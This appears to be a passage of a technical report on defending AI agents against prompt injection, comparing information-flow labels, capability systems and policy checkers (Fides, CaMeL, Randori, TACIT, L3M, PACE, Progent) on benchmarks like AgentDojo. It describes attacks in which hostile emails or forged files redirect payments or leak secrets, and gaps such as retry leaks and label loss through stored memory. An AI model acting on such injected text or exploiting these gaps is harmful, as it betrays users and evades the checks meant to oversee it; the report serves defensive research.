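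Secrecy works in the same way, but a single S mark is often too crude. A reply to Acme that quoted Acme's own invoice would carry S, and a rule against sending secrets outside the firm would block it. A finer label lists the people who may read the data. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex some sales figures, and Marco, who isn't supposed to have them yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, its reply may go only to people who could read both:

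{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore can't send the reply to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco in, the result would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go out. Reader lists combine by intersection because each new source can only narrow who may see the result. In this example, the labels prevent an accidental disclosure rather than an attack.

### Noninterference

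The calculation above covers one program and one mailbox. Researchers want a general property called noninterference, which means that changing untrusted inputs never changes a value labelled trusted, and changing secret inputs never changes a value labelled public.

To state this formally, imagine an observer at level *n* who can see only the values whose labels may flow to *n*. Two inputs *x* and *y* are indistinguishable to this observer, written *x* ~ₙ *y*, if they differ only in values the observer can't see. A program *P* has noninterference if, for every level *n*,

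*x* ~ₙ *y* implies *P*(*x*) ~ₙ *P*(*y*)

If *n* is {S}, the observer sees all trusted data, secret or not. Two mailboxes that differ only in the text of their emails look the same to this observer. Any account number that the program labels {S} must therefore be the same in both runs, whatever the outsider wrote.

Agents complicate the definition in two ways. A run may stop at a refused check or never finish, and a model's output varies from one run to the next. Garby and colleagues therefore compare probabilities. Let *μ* and *ν* give the probability of each visible outcome for the two inputs. Each may add up to less than 1, since some runs don't finish. The two are compatible if there is a third set of probabilities *ω* such that

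*μ*(*q*) ≤ *ω*(*q*) and *ν*(*q*) ≤ *ω*(*q*) for every outcome *q*, and the sum of all *ω*(*q*) is at most 1

Suppose the assistant normally pays the account on file in 90% of runs and stops in the other 10%, but always stops when the mailbox contains a certain hostile email. An *ω* that gives the payment a probability of 0.9 covers both cases, so the definition allows this. The outsider can prevent a payment but can't redirect one. Now suppose the email changes the chances of paying accounts A and B from 60% and 40% to 40% and 60%. To cover both cases, *ω* would need 0.6 for each account, or 1.2 in total, so the program fails the test. For programs that always finish, the probabilities with and without the hostile email must be identical.

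### Labels in Fides

An ordinary agent does badly under these rules because the first email it reads adds U to the label of its context window, and every later tool call inherits that mark. Fides, the Microsoft design that calls its planner again after every step, is meant to avoid this. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how Fides compares each part of a tool's result with the context's label. Parts that would make the context more restricted go into named variables, as in Willison's dual LLM pattern, and the planner sees the rest. The planner may also open a variable, but this adds the variable's marks to the context's label and limits what the agent may do afterwards.

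Fides checks calls against two basic policies. An action with real consequences, such as a payment, must come from a trusted context and use trusted values. A call that sends data out may send it only to people on the data's reader list.

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against Fides, whose planner could open a variable and carry on as if nothing had happened. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. (The researchers left out a few that AgentDojo had counted, such as Slack messages that the policies allowed, so the zero means that no attack broke a policy.)

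Variables therefore weren't needed to stop the attacks, but they let the agent complete more tasks with the checks on. Averaged over AgentDojo's four environments, the ordinary agent completed 84% of its tasks without checks and 42% with them. Fides completed 50% with them. The 8-point gain the paper reports is relative to the ordinary agent with checks, which had already halved its completion rate. With o1, a stronger model, the gain was 16 points.

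Fides also guarantees less than noninterference. Its labels track data that the agent copies, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If the invoice assistant delayed a payment whenever the firm's balance was low, a supplier could learn something about the balance without receiving any part of the figure. Costa and colleagues chose not to block such leaks, because doing so would effectively prevent the agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading a secret.

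### Two gaps in CaMeL's tracking

CaMeL, whose planner writes the whole program in advance, follows some of these indirect flows. If a secret decides which branch the program takes, CaMeL treats the steps inside that branch as secret too. Garby and colleagues found two ways information can still leak.

The first involves a branch that the program does not take. Suppose a program records that a customer is rich, then corrects the record if the balance is low. CaMeL makes the record secret when the program changes it. If the balance is high, the program skips the correction and the record stays public, so anyone who reads it learns that the balance is high. Software that tracks only what happens during a run doesn't apply a label when the program skips a change. J. S. Fenton described this problem in 1974.

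One remedy is to stop any run in which a secret condition is about to change something public. Another is to analyse the program before it runs, when the software can examine both branches. *SPA* (2026) does this, giving every step inside a branch or loop the marks of the condition that controls it.

The other gap comes from retries. CaMeL tracks labels inside its interpreter, but not in the ordinary loop that reruns the interpreter after a failure. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question about that secret. Most systems tolerate a leak of that size, but with unlimited retries an attacker can collect many answers, and 20 are enough to identify one value among about a million. CaMeL censors the error messages passed between attempts, which reduces the leak but isn't guaranteed to stop it.

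Garby and colleagues also noticed that CaMeL treated an untrusted value as trusted once a program had inserted it into a longer text. All of these faults are the kind of mistake programmers make when they track labels with hand-written rules, and they have little to do with language models. Rereading the rules is an unreliable way to find them all.

### A guarantee checked by machine

LLMbda is a small programming language that Garby and colleagues designed for writing agents. Every value has a label, and every rule for running a program specifies what happens to the labels. The conversation with the model also has a label, which gains the marks of each message sent. A program can make a temporary copy of the conversation, clear the copy, use it to read something untrusted, and then return to the original. This lets programmers write the division between planner and reader themselves instead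 of having it built in.

When the model answers with code, LLMbda runs it under the label of the conversation that produced it. So if the model read a hostile email in that conversation, everything the code computes carries the label U.

The researchers proved the probabilistic form of noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that generate and run code. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The interpreter that runs the agents and calls the model is also written in Lean, and the theorems apply directly to it. Usually a proof covers only a design, and programmers can introduce errors when they write the working software separately.

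Even with the theorem, a developer has to label each source correctly and put a check in front of every tool that matters. The theorem also treats all data sources as part of the program. This fits a simulated bank better than a real one, because the proof does not describe how a real bank behaves.

### The banking test

To test whether such a strict language was usable, Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori in it. Its planner first practises on made-up data, where mistakes do no harm and reveal nothing, and then writes the final program before it receives any real data. The program may include endorsements, explicit steps that relabel chosen untrusted data as trusted. Randori's payment tool requires a trusted recipient but accepts an untrusted amount, much like the rule for the invoice assistant.

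AgentDojo's banking environment has 16 tasks and 9 attacks. Three repetitions of each task-attack pair give 432 attacked runs for each model, or 1,296 for the three models tested with Randori. The researchers also ran CaMeL on two of the models, both with and without its policy checks. The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals, in percentage points.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
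|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% ± 18.9 | 65.0% ± 6.7 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 75.0% ± 20.0 | 63.4% ± 6.8 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% ± 22.0 | 59.5% ± 6.2 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori, no endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | 62.5% ± 24.2 | 60.2% ± 7.2 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori, no endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 54.2% ± 23.3 | 56.2% ± 6.8 | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% ± 23.4 | 71.1% ± 7.7 | 1 of 240 |
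| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% ± 21.4 | 72.2% ± 7.4 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% ± 26.6 | 30.0% ± 8.1 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% ± 26.6 | 41.5% ± 7.9 | 0 of 357 |

The researchers conclude that Randori is about as useful as CaMeL without its checks and about twice as useful as CaMeL with them. But the test had only 16 tasks, so the intervals are very wide. For GPT-5.2, Randori's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%, and CaMeL's without checks from 43% to 90%, so "about as useful" here means that the test did not show a clear difference. The interval for CaMeL with checks, 11% to 64%, also overlaps Randori's.

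The attacked runs give narrower intervals because there are 144 pairs of tasks and attacks. On both models, Randori is clearly ahead of CaMeL with checks in these runs, though its lead on MiMo-v2.5, 59.5% to 41.5%, is well short of double. But Randori is some way behind CaMeL without checks on that model. Many of CaMeL's attacked runs never completed, and the missing runs could have raised or lowered its figures.

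Part of Randori's lead over CaMeL comes from enforcing only some of CaMeL's policies. On MiMo-v2.5, removing endorsement lowered Randori's task completion rate by about 10 points to 54.2%, still above CaMeL's 37.5%.

The two security failures in 1,296 runs are less impressive than they sound. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needed a tool that no sensible program for the user's task would call, so writing the program in advance was enough to defeat it. Only the other 47 pairs could test the labels. Even with its checks off, when it enforces no policy, CaMeL failed in only 5 of 622 runs. These attacks were fixed in advance, and very few of them needed labels to stop them. The theorem is better evidence for LLMbda. It shows that if a program contains no endorsements, the tools' checks hold even when an attacker controls every untrusted input.

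### When everything becomes restricted

A union of labels can add marks but never remove them. As an agent works, more of its data is marked untrusted or secret, and the checks block more of its calls. Researchers call this label creep. Microsoft added Fides to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature in May 2026, and its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) lists label creep among the limitations. Once an untrusted bug report enters the context, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless the developer removes the report.

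The problem is worse in systems with several agents, because each agent passes its labels to the next. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this with thousands of invented tasks and no language model, and measured the share of tool calls that ended up labeled sensitive. In tasks with 20 tool calls, 4 of them sensitive, that share was about 5 percentage points higher when five agents communicated through a central coordinator than when they could all contact one another directly, because the coordinator picks up the labels of everything it relays. Labels spread less when there were more agents, or when only a few particular agents had the sensitive tools. But in densely connected systems, the number of links to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents.

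Gregory and colleagues conclude that no arrangement of agents can prevent the loss entirely. Their simulation guaranteed this result because it had no way to remove a mark. The study does add an estimate of how much the arrangement matters.

More precise tracking would also help. Costa and colleagues mention a method that finds which inputs influenced a model's answer, then regenerates the answer from those inputs alone, so that the answer carries only their labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests attaching a measure of influence to each label, or studying the model's internals to trace where an answer came from. It treats both as open research.

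### Choosing what to label

Someone has to decide how much data each label covers. One label for a whole email is simple, but it gives the sender's address and the body the same level of trust, even though a mail server can often authenticate the address. Costa and colleagues labelled individual fields. In their test, they marked as untrusted every field that any AgentDojo attack used. This made the labels complete for those attacks, but a real firm has no list of the fields that attackers will use.

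Microsoft has tried simpler labels in a working product. Together with GitHub, it extended GitHub's MCP server to mark files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. The server sends the labels in a general metadata field that MCP already provides. An experimental mode of GitHub's command-line coding agent checks them, so an agent that has read a stranger's issue and then a private file can't post to a public page. This would have prevented the theft from private repositories that the NSA described. But if an employee pasted a stranger's bug report into a private repository, the text would count as trusted.

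Storing data can also remove its label, as happened with ChatGPT's memory. If the invoice assistant saved the outsider's number in the supplier records without its label, the number would be marked {S} when the assistant read it back, and it would pass the payment tool's check.

Forgotten labels are another risk. The Agent Framework treats data from a tool with no label as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets a label weakens security without causing an error that someone might notice. This reverses the old principle of fail-safe defaults. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should change this default.

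A digital signature doesn't solve the problem either. It proves where data came from, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that it doesn't prove the data is safe or correct.

### Controlled exceptions

Few agents could work if marks were permanent. Endorsement removes the U mark from chosen data so that a program can treat it as trusted. Declassification removes the S mark, or adds readers, so that a program can release the data.

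Endorsement is easiest to defend when the data can take only a few values. If a reader sorts an email into one of eight categories, an outsider can influence the choice, but the choice carries only three bits, too little to hold a new instruction. Labels in Fides can also record whether a value is a yes or no, a choice from a list or free text, although Costa and colleagues left this out of their tests. The size of a value is only a rough guide to the harm it can do, since a single bit is enough to cause harm if it decides whether to pay today.

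In LLMbda, an endorsement has no effect if untrusted data influenced whether the program reached it. A hostile email therefore can't get itself marked as trusted directly. This could still happen in two stages if a program endorsed some text too early and the model then wrote code based on that text, because the new code could make further endorsements. Garby and colleagues suggest adding a third mark to endorsed data and refusing to endorse the same data twice. They haven't proved exactly what this achieves, but they did prove that endorsement can't be used to leak secrets, because it changes only the integrity part of a label.

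An exception can cover a piece of data or a single action. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email containing ten jobs for the agent. A user could endorse the email once or approve ten separate tool calls. The paper's agent, Prudentia, which is built on Fides, can request either, and on AgentDojo it needed up to 1.9 times fewer human interventions than Fides. But a single endorsement would also cover an eleventh job that an outsider had slipped into the email.

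Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out declassification. They prefer to have the user approve each release, because whether it is right to reveal something depends on who will receive it and why. *Agent libOS* (2026) similarly limits each release to one use, one recipient and one exact message, though it can't control what the recipient does with the message afterwards. Microsoft's sample rule for messages in Teams lets an agent send data to new readers if the decision came from a trusted context. Otherwise, the agent must ask the user, who sees which people would gain access.

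### A file that the user wants the agent to obey

Both successful attacks on Randori were against the same task. The user asks the agent to read a text file and make the payment it describes, but the attacker has replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. GPT-5.2 wrote a program that endorsed the file's contents, because the task was impossible otherwise, and the money went to the attacker. With endorsement turned off, Randori blocked the attack, but it would have blocked the genuine payment too. CaMeL's designers had a similar case in their own tests and consider it outside the set of attacks their system is meant to stop.

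Another banking task asks the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. With CaMeL's checks off, its planner sometimes wrote a program with a branch for every available tool. The planner never read the file, so the two models were still separate, but the file's contents determined which tools the agent used.

Garby and colleagues think information-flow control cannot stop these attacks, because detecting them would mean judging the file's contents. A more detailed label would help in some cases. If the file store recorded everyone who had changed the file, a rule could accept a bill that only Dana's colleagues had edited. But bills usually come from outside the firm. When Dana asks the assistant to pay whatever bill is in the supplier's file, the real file and the forged one have the same label, so any rule that allows payment from the real file will also allow it from the forged one.

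## What do capabilities add?

The invoice assistant cannot use a label to tell the genuine bill from the forged one, but it would not need to if Acme's registered account were the only one it could pay. Capabilities, which Hardy preferred, can impose this limit. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names an object and carries the right to use it, so a program that holds no capability for an account cannot even form a request to pay it.

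### A name and a right in one reference

Most systems separate names from permissions. When a program names a file or an account, the system checks an access list of who may use it. A capability is a reference that also serves as the permission, so a program gets access by presenting it. The operating system or the programming language prevents programs from constructing a capability from a name or a number.

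Under this arrangement, a customer of Hardy's compiler would have given it a reference to an output file instead of a file name. The compiler would have used that reference to write the debugging output and its own reference to write the statistics. The customer had no reference to the billing file to give, so the compiler could not have overwritten that file.

For the invoice assistant, software outside the model could create one right after Dana makes her request:

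```
action:   pay
payee:    Acme's registered account
limit:    1,500
uses:     1
expires:  Friday, 18:00
```

The model chooses an amount, but the call has no field for an account number. Even if the model acts on the outsider's email, the money cannot go to the new account. With a gateway that looks up account numbers, the model could still pay the wrong supplier, but here it has the right to pay only this one.

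### How rights spread, narrow and end

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces capabilities to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn. It traces a refined version, the object-capability model, to Mark Miller's 2006 doctoral thesis. In that model, a program consists of objects that send one another messages, and an object can affect another only if it holds a reference to it.

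An object can get a reference in four ways. It can hold one when the system starts, receive one from its creator, or get one by creating a new object. It can also receive one in a message from an object that holds that reference and can already reach the recipient. An engineer can therefore map the references and work out the most that a hijacked part could do. If the part that reads mail has no chain of references leading to the payment service, no email can make it send a payment.

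A holder can narrow a right before passing it on. Suppose the assistant gives part of its work to a second agent. The assistant can create an object that holds the original right but accepts payments only up to 500, and hand over that object. The second agent can narrow the right again but cannot get the original.

Revoking a right takes some planning, because a reference normally works for as long as it exists. The usual method is to hand out a forwarding object, which passes requests to the real one, and to keep a switch that turns it off. Turning it off also cuts off anyone the holder has passed the forwarding object to. Revocation is simpler with an access list, since an administrator can just delete a name.

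"Capability" has other meanings in discussions of agents. AI researchers use it for a model's skill, such as writing code. MCP clients and servers declare "capabilities" to agree on which protocol features to use, and these declarations, as *Agent libOS* points out, give an agent no authority. In CaMeL, capabilities are tags that the interpreter attaches to values to record where each value came from and who may read it. The tags grant no rights to a program that holds a tagged value, and a separate policy determines what the program may do with it.

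### Rights that a compiler can track

In TACIT, a system by Odersky and colleagues, the model writes short Scala 3 programs instead of calling tools directly, and the compiler checks each program before it runs. An experimental Scala feature records in each value's type which capabilities that value can reach. For example, the type of a function that sends mail lists the capability to send mail. A function whose type lists no capabilities is pure, meaning that it can compute a result but cannot affect anything outside itself.

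TACIT's own examples use files. The sketch below applies the same two patterns to the invoice assistant:

```
// Trying to keep a right after it has ended
val later = requestPayment(acme, limit = 1500): pay =>
  () => pay.send(1200)                  // rejected

// Working on a confidential file
val contract = readClassified("acme-contract.txt")
contract.map(text => text.length)       // accepted
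contract.map(text => mail.send(text))   // rejected
```

In the first part, `requestPayment` creates the right, passes it to the indented block and ends it when the block finishes. The block would return a function that makes the payment later. That function's type refers to `pay`, which does not exist outside the block, so the compiler rejects the program.

In the second part, `readClassified` returns the contract in a sealed container. The `map` operation applies a function to the contents and seals the result. It accepts only pure functions, so it allows one that counts the characters but rejects one that emails them, because emailing uses the right to send mail.

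The model that writes the program never receives the sealed text. If the program prints it, the model sees only asterisks, while the user sees the contents on a separate channel. A second, trusted model with no tools can summarise the contract, and the summary stays sealed too. Systems that track labels as a program runs can lose a label once the text enters a model's conversation, and this design avoids that weakness.

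The compiler handles only part of the enforcement. For example, TACIT checks at run time whether a file lies inside the permitted folder. Machine-checked proofs exist for the underlying type system, but Odersky and colleagues have yet to prove that the restricted form of Scala that agents use provides all the guarantees claimed for it.

TACIT was tested on a software project with a folder of secrets. The trials paired 12 ordinary tasks with 10 injected texts and added 11 requests in which the user asked for the secrets directly or pretended to be entitled to them. With the secrets sealed, neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor MiniMax M2.5 revealed any in 131 trials each. With the secrets in plain text, Claude revealed them in 2 trials and MiniMax in 11. Only 3 of those 13 leaks came from injected text, so the experiment is mainly evidence about dishonest users. Sealing the secrets did not reduce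 the share of ordinary tasks completed, which was 99.2% for Claude and 90.0% for MiniMax.

The researchers also ran TACIT on AgentDojo and compared its task completion with the figures that CaMeL's designers had published.

| AgentDojo environment | CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL, o4-mini | TACIT, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Office | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
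| Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

Odersky and colleagues call the two systems comparable in usefulness. That overstates TACIT's usefulness with o4-mini, since its completion rate was 28 points lower than the other system's on the office tasks and 21 points lower on the Slack tasks. Under AgentDojo's scoring, one attack in 1,926 attempts succeeded against each system. In TACIT's case, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review that mentioned the attacker's hotel. The comparison doesn't include results for the same models without protection, so it doesn't show how many attacks the type checker stopped.

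Models did about as well at their tasks when they wrote Scala instead of making ordinary tool calls. On simulated customer service tasks, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 points higher with Scala, perhaps because the compiler's error messages helped them. On a set of real software bugs, MiniMax fixed 41.7% with Scala and 43.3% without it.

### Tokens that every operation requires

Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, describe a system from Amazon designed on the assumption that an attacker's text has already taken over the model, which will follow any instructions in that text. The remaining question is how much such a model can do.

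A person first writes a grant, which lists the folders, code branches, websites and other resources the agent may use. When the agent starts, L3M creates a capability token for each kind of access in the grant. Each token is a value inside the program, not an access token for an outside service.

L3M groups the operations that reach the outside world into effect classes, such as reading files or using the network. A tool can reach the network only through the network class. That class has one operation, which requires a network token that lists the permitted hosts. L3M offers the model only the tools that the model's tokens cover. The code that contacts the operating system then checks each request against the token's limits again.

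L3M is written in Lean, the language also used for LLMbda's proofs. L3M's build process rejects any code that would create a token outside the module responsible for it. This matters because agents in L3M can write new tools for themselves. Each such tool's type lists the effect classes it uses, and the tool receives only tokens that the agent who wrote it already holds. An agent can therefore automate a tedious job without gaining access to anything new.

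An agent can also start other agents under narrower grants. If it requests more for a new agent than it has itself, L3M refuses the request instead of trimming it. When an agent is retired, L3M deletes its grant and those of all the agents below it.

Eisenach and colleagues proved several of these rules in Lean, including that a new agent's grant never exceeds its parent's. They also found that an agent can exceed the grant at the top of the tree, because each agent gets access to its parent's own branches, which the top grant does not list. They proved a bound that allows for this. The theorems cover individual checks. The researchers argue that the checks work together as a whole but have not proved it, and they rely on the build process rather than a theorem to prevent forged tokens.

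The experiment measured how much these limits hindered the agent's work and included no attacks. Claude Opus 5 had three attempts at each of 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work.

| Configuration | Tasks solved in at least one of three attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, permission checks off | 59.5% |
| L3M with a shell, no review of calls | 41.7% |
| L3M without a shell | 27.0% |
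| L3M without a shell or self-written tools | 24.3% |

Without a shell, a program that runs typed commands, the agent had only tools whose effects L3M could undo or whose access was limited by a token. The number of successful attempts fell from 34 with the shell to 18 without it, so these tools could do about half of what the shell could. Eisenach and colleagues put the share at about two thirds. The gap between Claude Code and L3M with a shell probably has more to do with L3M's untuned prompts and tools than with its limits on authority.

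### Checks at the moment of action

Agent libOS enforces rights while the agent is running. Each capability is a record that specifies a resource, the permitted operations, and who issued and holds the capability. It can also have an expiry time and a maximum number of uses. The runtime checks these records in the code that accesses the resource, so the same checks apply when an agent gains a new skill or writes a new tool. A separate limit for the current task can restrict the agent further.

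When an agent passes a right to another agent, it can keep the right the same or narrow it. Agent libOS also prevents a copy started from an agent's saved state from recovering a right that was revoked after the save. The runtime does this by comparing the saved rights with the current ones.

Agent libOS follows the classic model except that a request names a resource, and the runtime checks whether the agent holds a capability that covers it. If an agent held rights from two people, the request might not show whose right the agent was using, which was the problem with Hardy's compiler.

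In 33 scripted tasks, Agent libOS allowed none of the unauthorised actions and blocked none of the 119 permitted ones. Three simpler set-ups each let through 20 unauthorised actions. A script chose every action, so the test shows how the checks behave but not how a model would. The test also exercised some checks only lightly. With the rule against widening a right when delegating it switched off, for example, only one unauthorised action got through. A real model also completed all 12 runs of four longer jobs, such as maintaining code and handling a refund, without exceeding its authority.

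*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks each tool call immediately before it runs, against rights derived from the user's authenticated request. Each right has limits on its purpose, resource, arguments, budget and lifetime. Text from the model or a tool cannot create a right or widen one. PACE freezes the call's arguments, works out what effects the call would have, and checks every effect against the rights. For the invoice assistant, a payment to the outsider's account would be an effect that Dana's request doesn't cover.

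PACE also traces possible paths from secrets and untrusted text to the call, and this path check can block a call too. Li and colleagues switched the parts on and off in 1,167 test cases with the model Qwen 3.8 27B, which allows a rare direct measurement of what a capability check contributes. These are the results for the AgentDojo cases:

| Protection | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
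| None | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Path check only | 0.0% | 13.6% |
| Capability check only | 0.0% | 64.6% |
| Complete PACE | 0.0% | 67.2% |

Both checks stopped every attack, but the path check also stopped most of the useful work, because an agent can do little if nothing it reads may influence its actions. The capability check allowed such influence as long as the user had authorised the resulting action. On a benchmark of attacks on personal assistants, the capability check alone reduced the attack success rate from 41.4% to zero, while the path check alone reduced it to 31.0%.

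Across eight full benchmarks and three models, PACE had the lowest attack success rate, or tied for it, in 76 of 79 comparisons. It reduced usefulness by at most three percentage points. However, on the ablation's sample from AgentDyn, the benchmark of open-ended tasks, the completion rate fell from 66.7% to 33.3%. With GPT-5.6 Luna, 30.8% of attacks in the harder version of InjecAgent still succeeded, down from 50.5%.

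The comparisons with other defences need some care. In these runs, CaMeL let through as many as 36% of the attacks in one AgentDojo group, while its designers' published figures include one successful attack in 1,926. A difference that large suggests that CaMeL was set up differently. Li and colleagues proved their guarantees for a strict version of PACE but tested a more permissive one, which can restore a call that the path check has blocked.

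An automated search for attacks then covered 30 cases in which the attacker's goal lay outside the user's request. It succeeded in 21 cases against the unprotected agent and in none against PACE. With only 30 cases, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as 11%. The test also deliberately left out attacker goals that the agent's rights would allow.

### Where ambient authority returns

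A capability is only as narrow as the operation it permits. For example, the right to run any command in an ordinary shell covers every file and program that the user's account can reach. Commands refer to these files and programs by name in plain text, so inside the shell the agent is again using names with ambient authority.

Each of these systems faces this problem. TACIT can restrict an agent to a list of commands, but the compiler cannot check what a command does once it starts. L3M offers a shell in a sandbox with no network access, and by default a second model reviews each command. L3M also has an unrestricted shell, which its security argument explicitly does not cover.

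A list of permitted commands restricts an agent less than it appears to. For example, Git, which most developers use to track changes to code, has options and settings that can make it run other programs or contact other servers. Agent libOS therefore doesn't let the model write Git commands and instead offers fixed operations, such as comparing two versions or sending changes to a server already on file. An agent that also had the right to run other programs could still avoid this restriction by starting Git from one of them.

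A browser has the same weakness if the user is logged in to several sites. The right to click and type in it includes the right to use every login. A narrower right would have to cover only one site and one kind of request, and something outside the page would have to enforce it.

Databases often accept any query that the login permits. L3M treats queries to Amazon's Redshift data warehouse as having no built-in limit, so each one goes to review by default. The firm could create a database account that can read only one table, or put a small service in front of the database to handle only one kind of lookup, such as finding the account number on file for a given supplier. That service would still have the broad login, so the firm would have to trust its code.

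The same applies to the invoice assistant's right to pay Acme. If the bank accepts only a token that allows any payment, some component has to hold that token and enforce the narrower right. The model must be able to use the token only through that component.

### Misuse within a right

The right to pay Acme up to 1,500 does not ensure that the firm owes Acme anything. A forged invoice could make the assistant pay 1,500 instead of 1,200, or pay a bill twice if the right allowed two uses. The capability would not prevent these mistakes, but the loss would be much smaller than from a payment to a stranger, because the money would go to a known supplier, who could return it.

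Two rights that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. An agent that is allowed to read a secret key and publish code can copy the key into the code. Each action is within the agent's rights, so L3M would allow both. Labels could catch this, but ordinary capabilities would not, because they cover each action separately. TACIT's sealed containers combine labels and capabilities for data that someone has marked as confidential.

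Another solution is to divide the rights between two agents. Eisenach and colleagues describe a private agent that can read a project's source code but has no network access, and a researcher that can use the network but cannot read the code. They communicate only by messages. Let *S* be the source code, *M* everything the private agent sends to the researcher, *E* everything the researcher sends out, and *Z* the information that is already public. If *M* always has a fixed length of *k* bytes and the agents have no other way to communicate, then

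*I*(*S*; *E* | *Z*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *M* | *Z*) ≤ 8*k* bits

Here *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The researcher cannot reveal more about the code than it received, however much it sends. This limit works well against the theft of a whole project but poorly for small secrets, since a 100-byte message has room for three 32-byte encryption keys. The bound also fails if the private agent can signal through the timing or number of its messages. L3M does not yet enforce a limit on *k*.

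### Which rights a request needs

All these systems assume that somebody has chosen suitable rights. L3M leaves the choice to the person who writes the first grant. If that person gives one agent both the private code and access to any website, L3M will enforce the grant as written. PACE derives rights from the request, but in the experiments it used policies and tool descriptions that the researchers had prepared for each benchmark. A firm using PACE would have to write its own policies and tool descriptions.

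Dana's request to pay this week's Acme invoice is an easy case because it names the supplier, the firm already has the account on file, and previous invoices suggest a sensible limit. If she asked the assistant to pay all of this week's bills, nobody could list the suppliers until the assistant had opened the mail, which includes the outsider's message.

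## Who should decide what an agent may do?

The invoice assistant needs limits even when a request doesn't name the suppliers. Developers can write fixed rules, or a model can derive rules from the user's request. A second model can also judge each action as the agent proposes it, or the user can approve each one.

| Source of the decision | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' fixed rules | Outside text cannot change them | Their authors don't know what each user will ask for |
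| Rules that a model derives from the request | They fit the task, and the model can write them before it reads any outside text | The request may be vague or leave out something the rules need |
| A second model that judges each action | It can handle cases that nobody foresaw | It makes mistakes, and the text it reads can mislead it |
| The user's approval | The user knows what they meant | People get tired, and a prompt may not show what an action will do |

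In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 research systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions. The designers mostly wanted little work for the user, rules with a precise formal meaning, and enforcement by ordinary software instead of a model, but none of the systems fully achieved all three. The five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tried in May and June 2026 mostly offered a choice between frequent permission prompts and an automatic reviewer that users could neither inspect nor control. They found no way to set permissions for the remote browser that ChatGPT's agent mode operates.

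### Rules about tools and their arguments

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, combine fixed rules with rules that a model derives. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool under certain conditions. A rule for the invoice assistant might look like this:

```
allow make_payment
  when { supplier == "Acme" and account == "<Acme's account>"
         and amount <= 1500 }
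```

Ordinary software checks every tool call against the policy before it runs. It applies the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. After blocking a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user what to do, or return an error message so the agent can try something else. A payment to the outsider's account would fail the second condition, however persuasive the email was.

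A model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside data. Dana's request doesn't contain Acme's account number, so the model can add the number to the policy only after a tool has returned it. Progent handles such updates in two steps. The model first decides whether a tool call might require a new policy, without seeing the call's result. If so, it writes the new policy after seeing the result, so hostile text in the result could influence the policy.

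Progent therefore checks each update. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ is a narrowing if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

An SMT solver, a program that checks whether a logical formula can be true, searches for a call that the new policy allows and the old one does not. If no such call exists, the update takes effect automatically. Otherwise the update is an expansion and needs approval. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can therefore only stay the same or shrink.

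Suppose the first policy allows no payments, and the outsider's email leads the model to propose allowing a payment to the new account. Somebody can refuse this change because it is an expansion. But suppose the first policy already allows payments to Acme at any account. A new policy that allows only the outsider's account permits fewer calls, so it counts as a narrowing. It takes effect without approval because the solver can prove that the agent has gained no new rights, although it can't prove that the agent has kept the correct ones.

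A fixed rule could close this gap. Progent lets an organisation add generic policies that take priority over the model's, so the firm could forbid payments to any account outside an approved list.

### Progent's results

Shi, He and colleagues tested Progent using GPT-4o both as the agent and to write its policies. In the main tests, the software approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did without protection.

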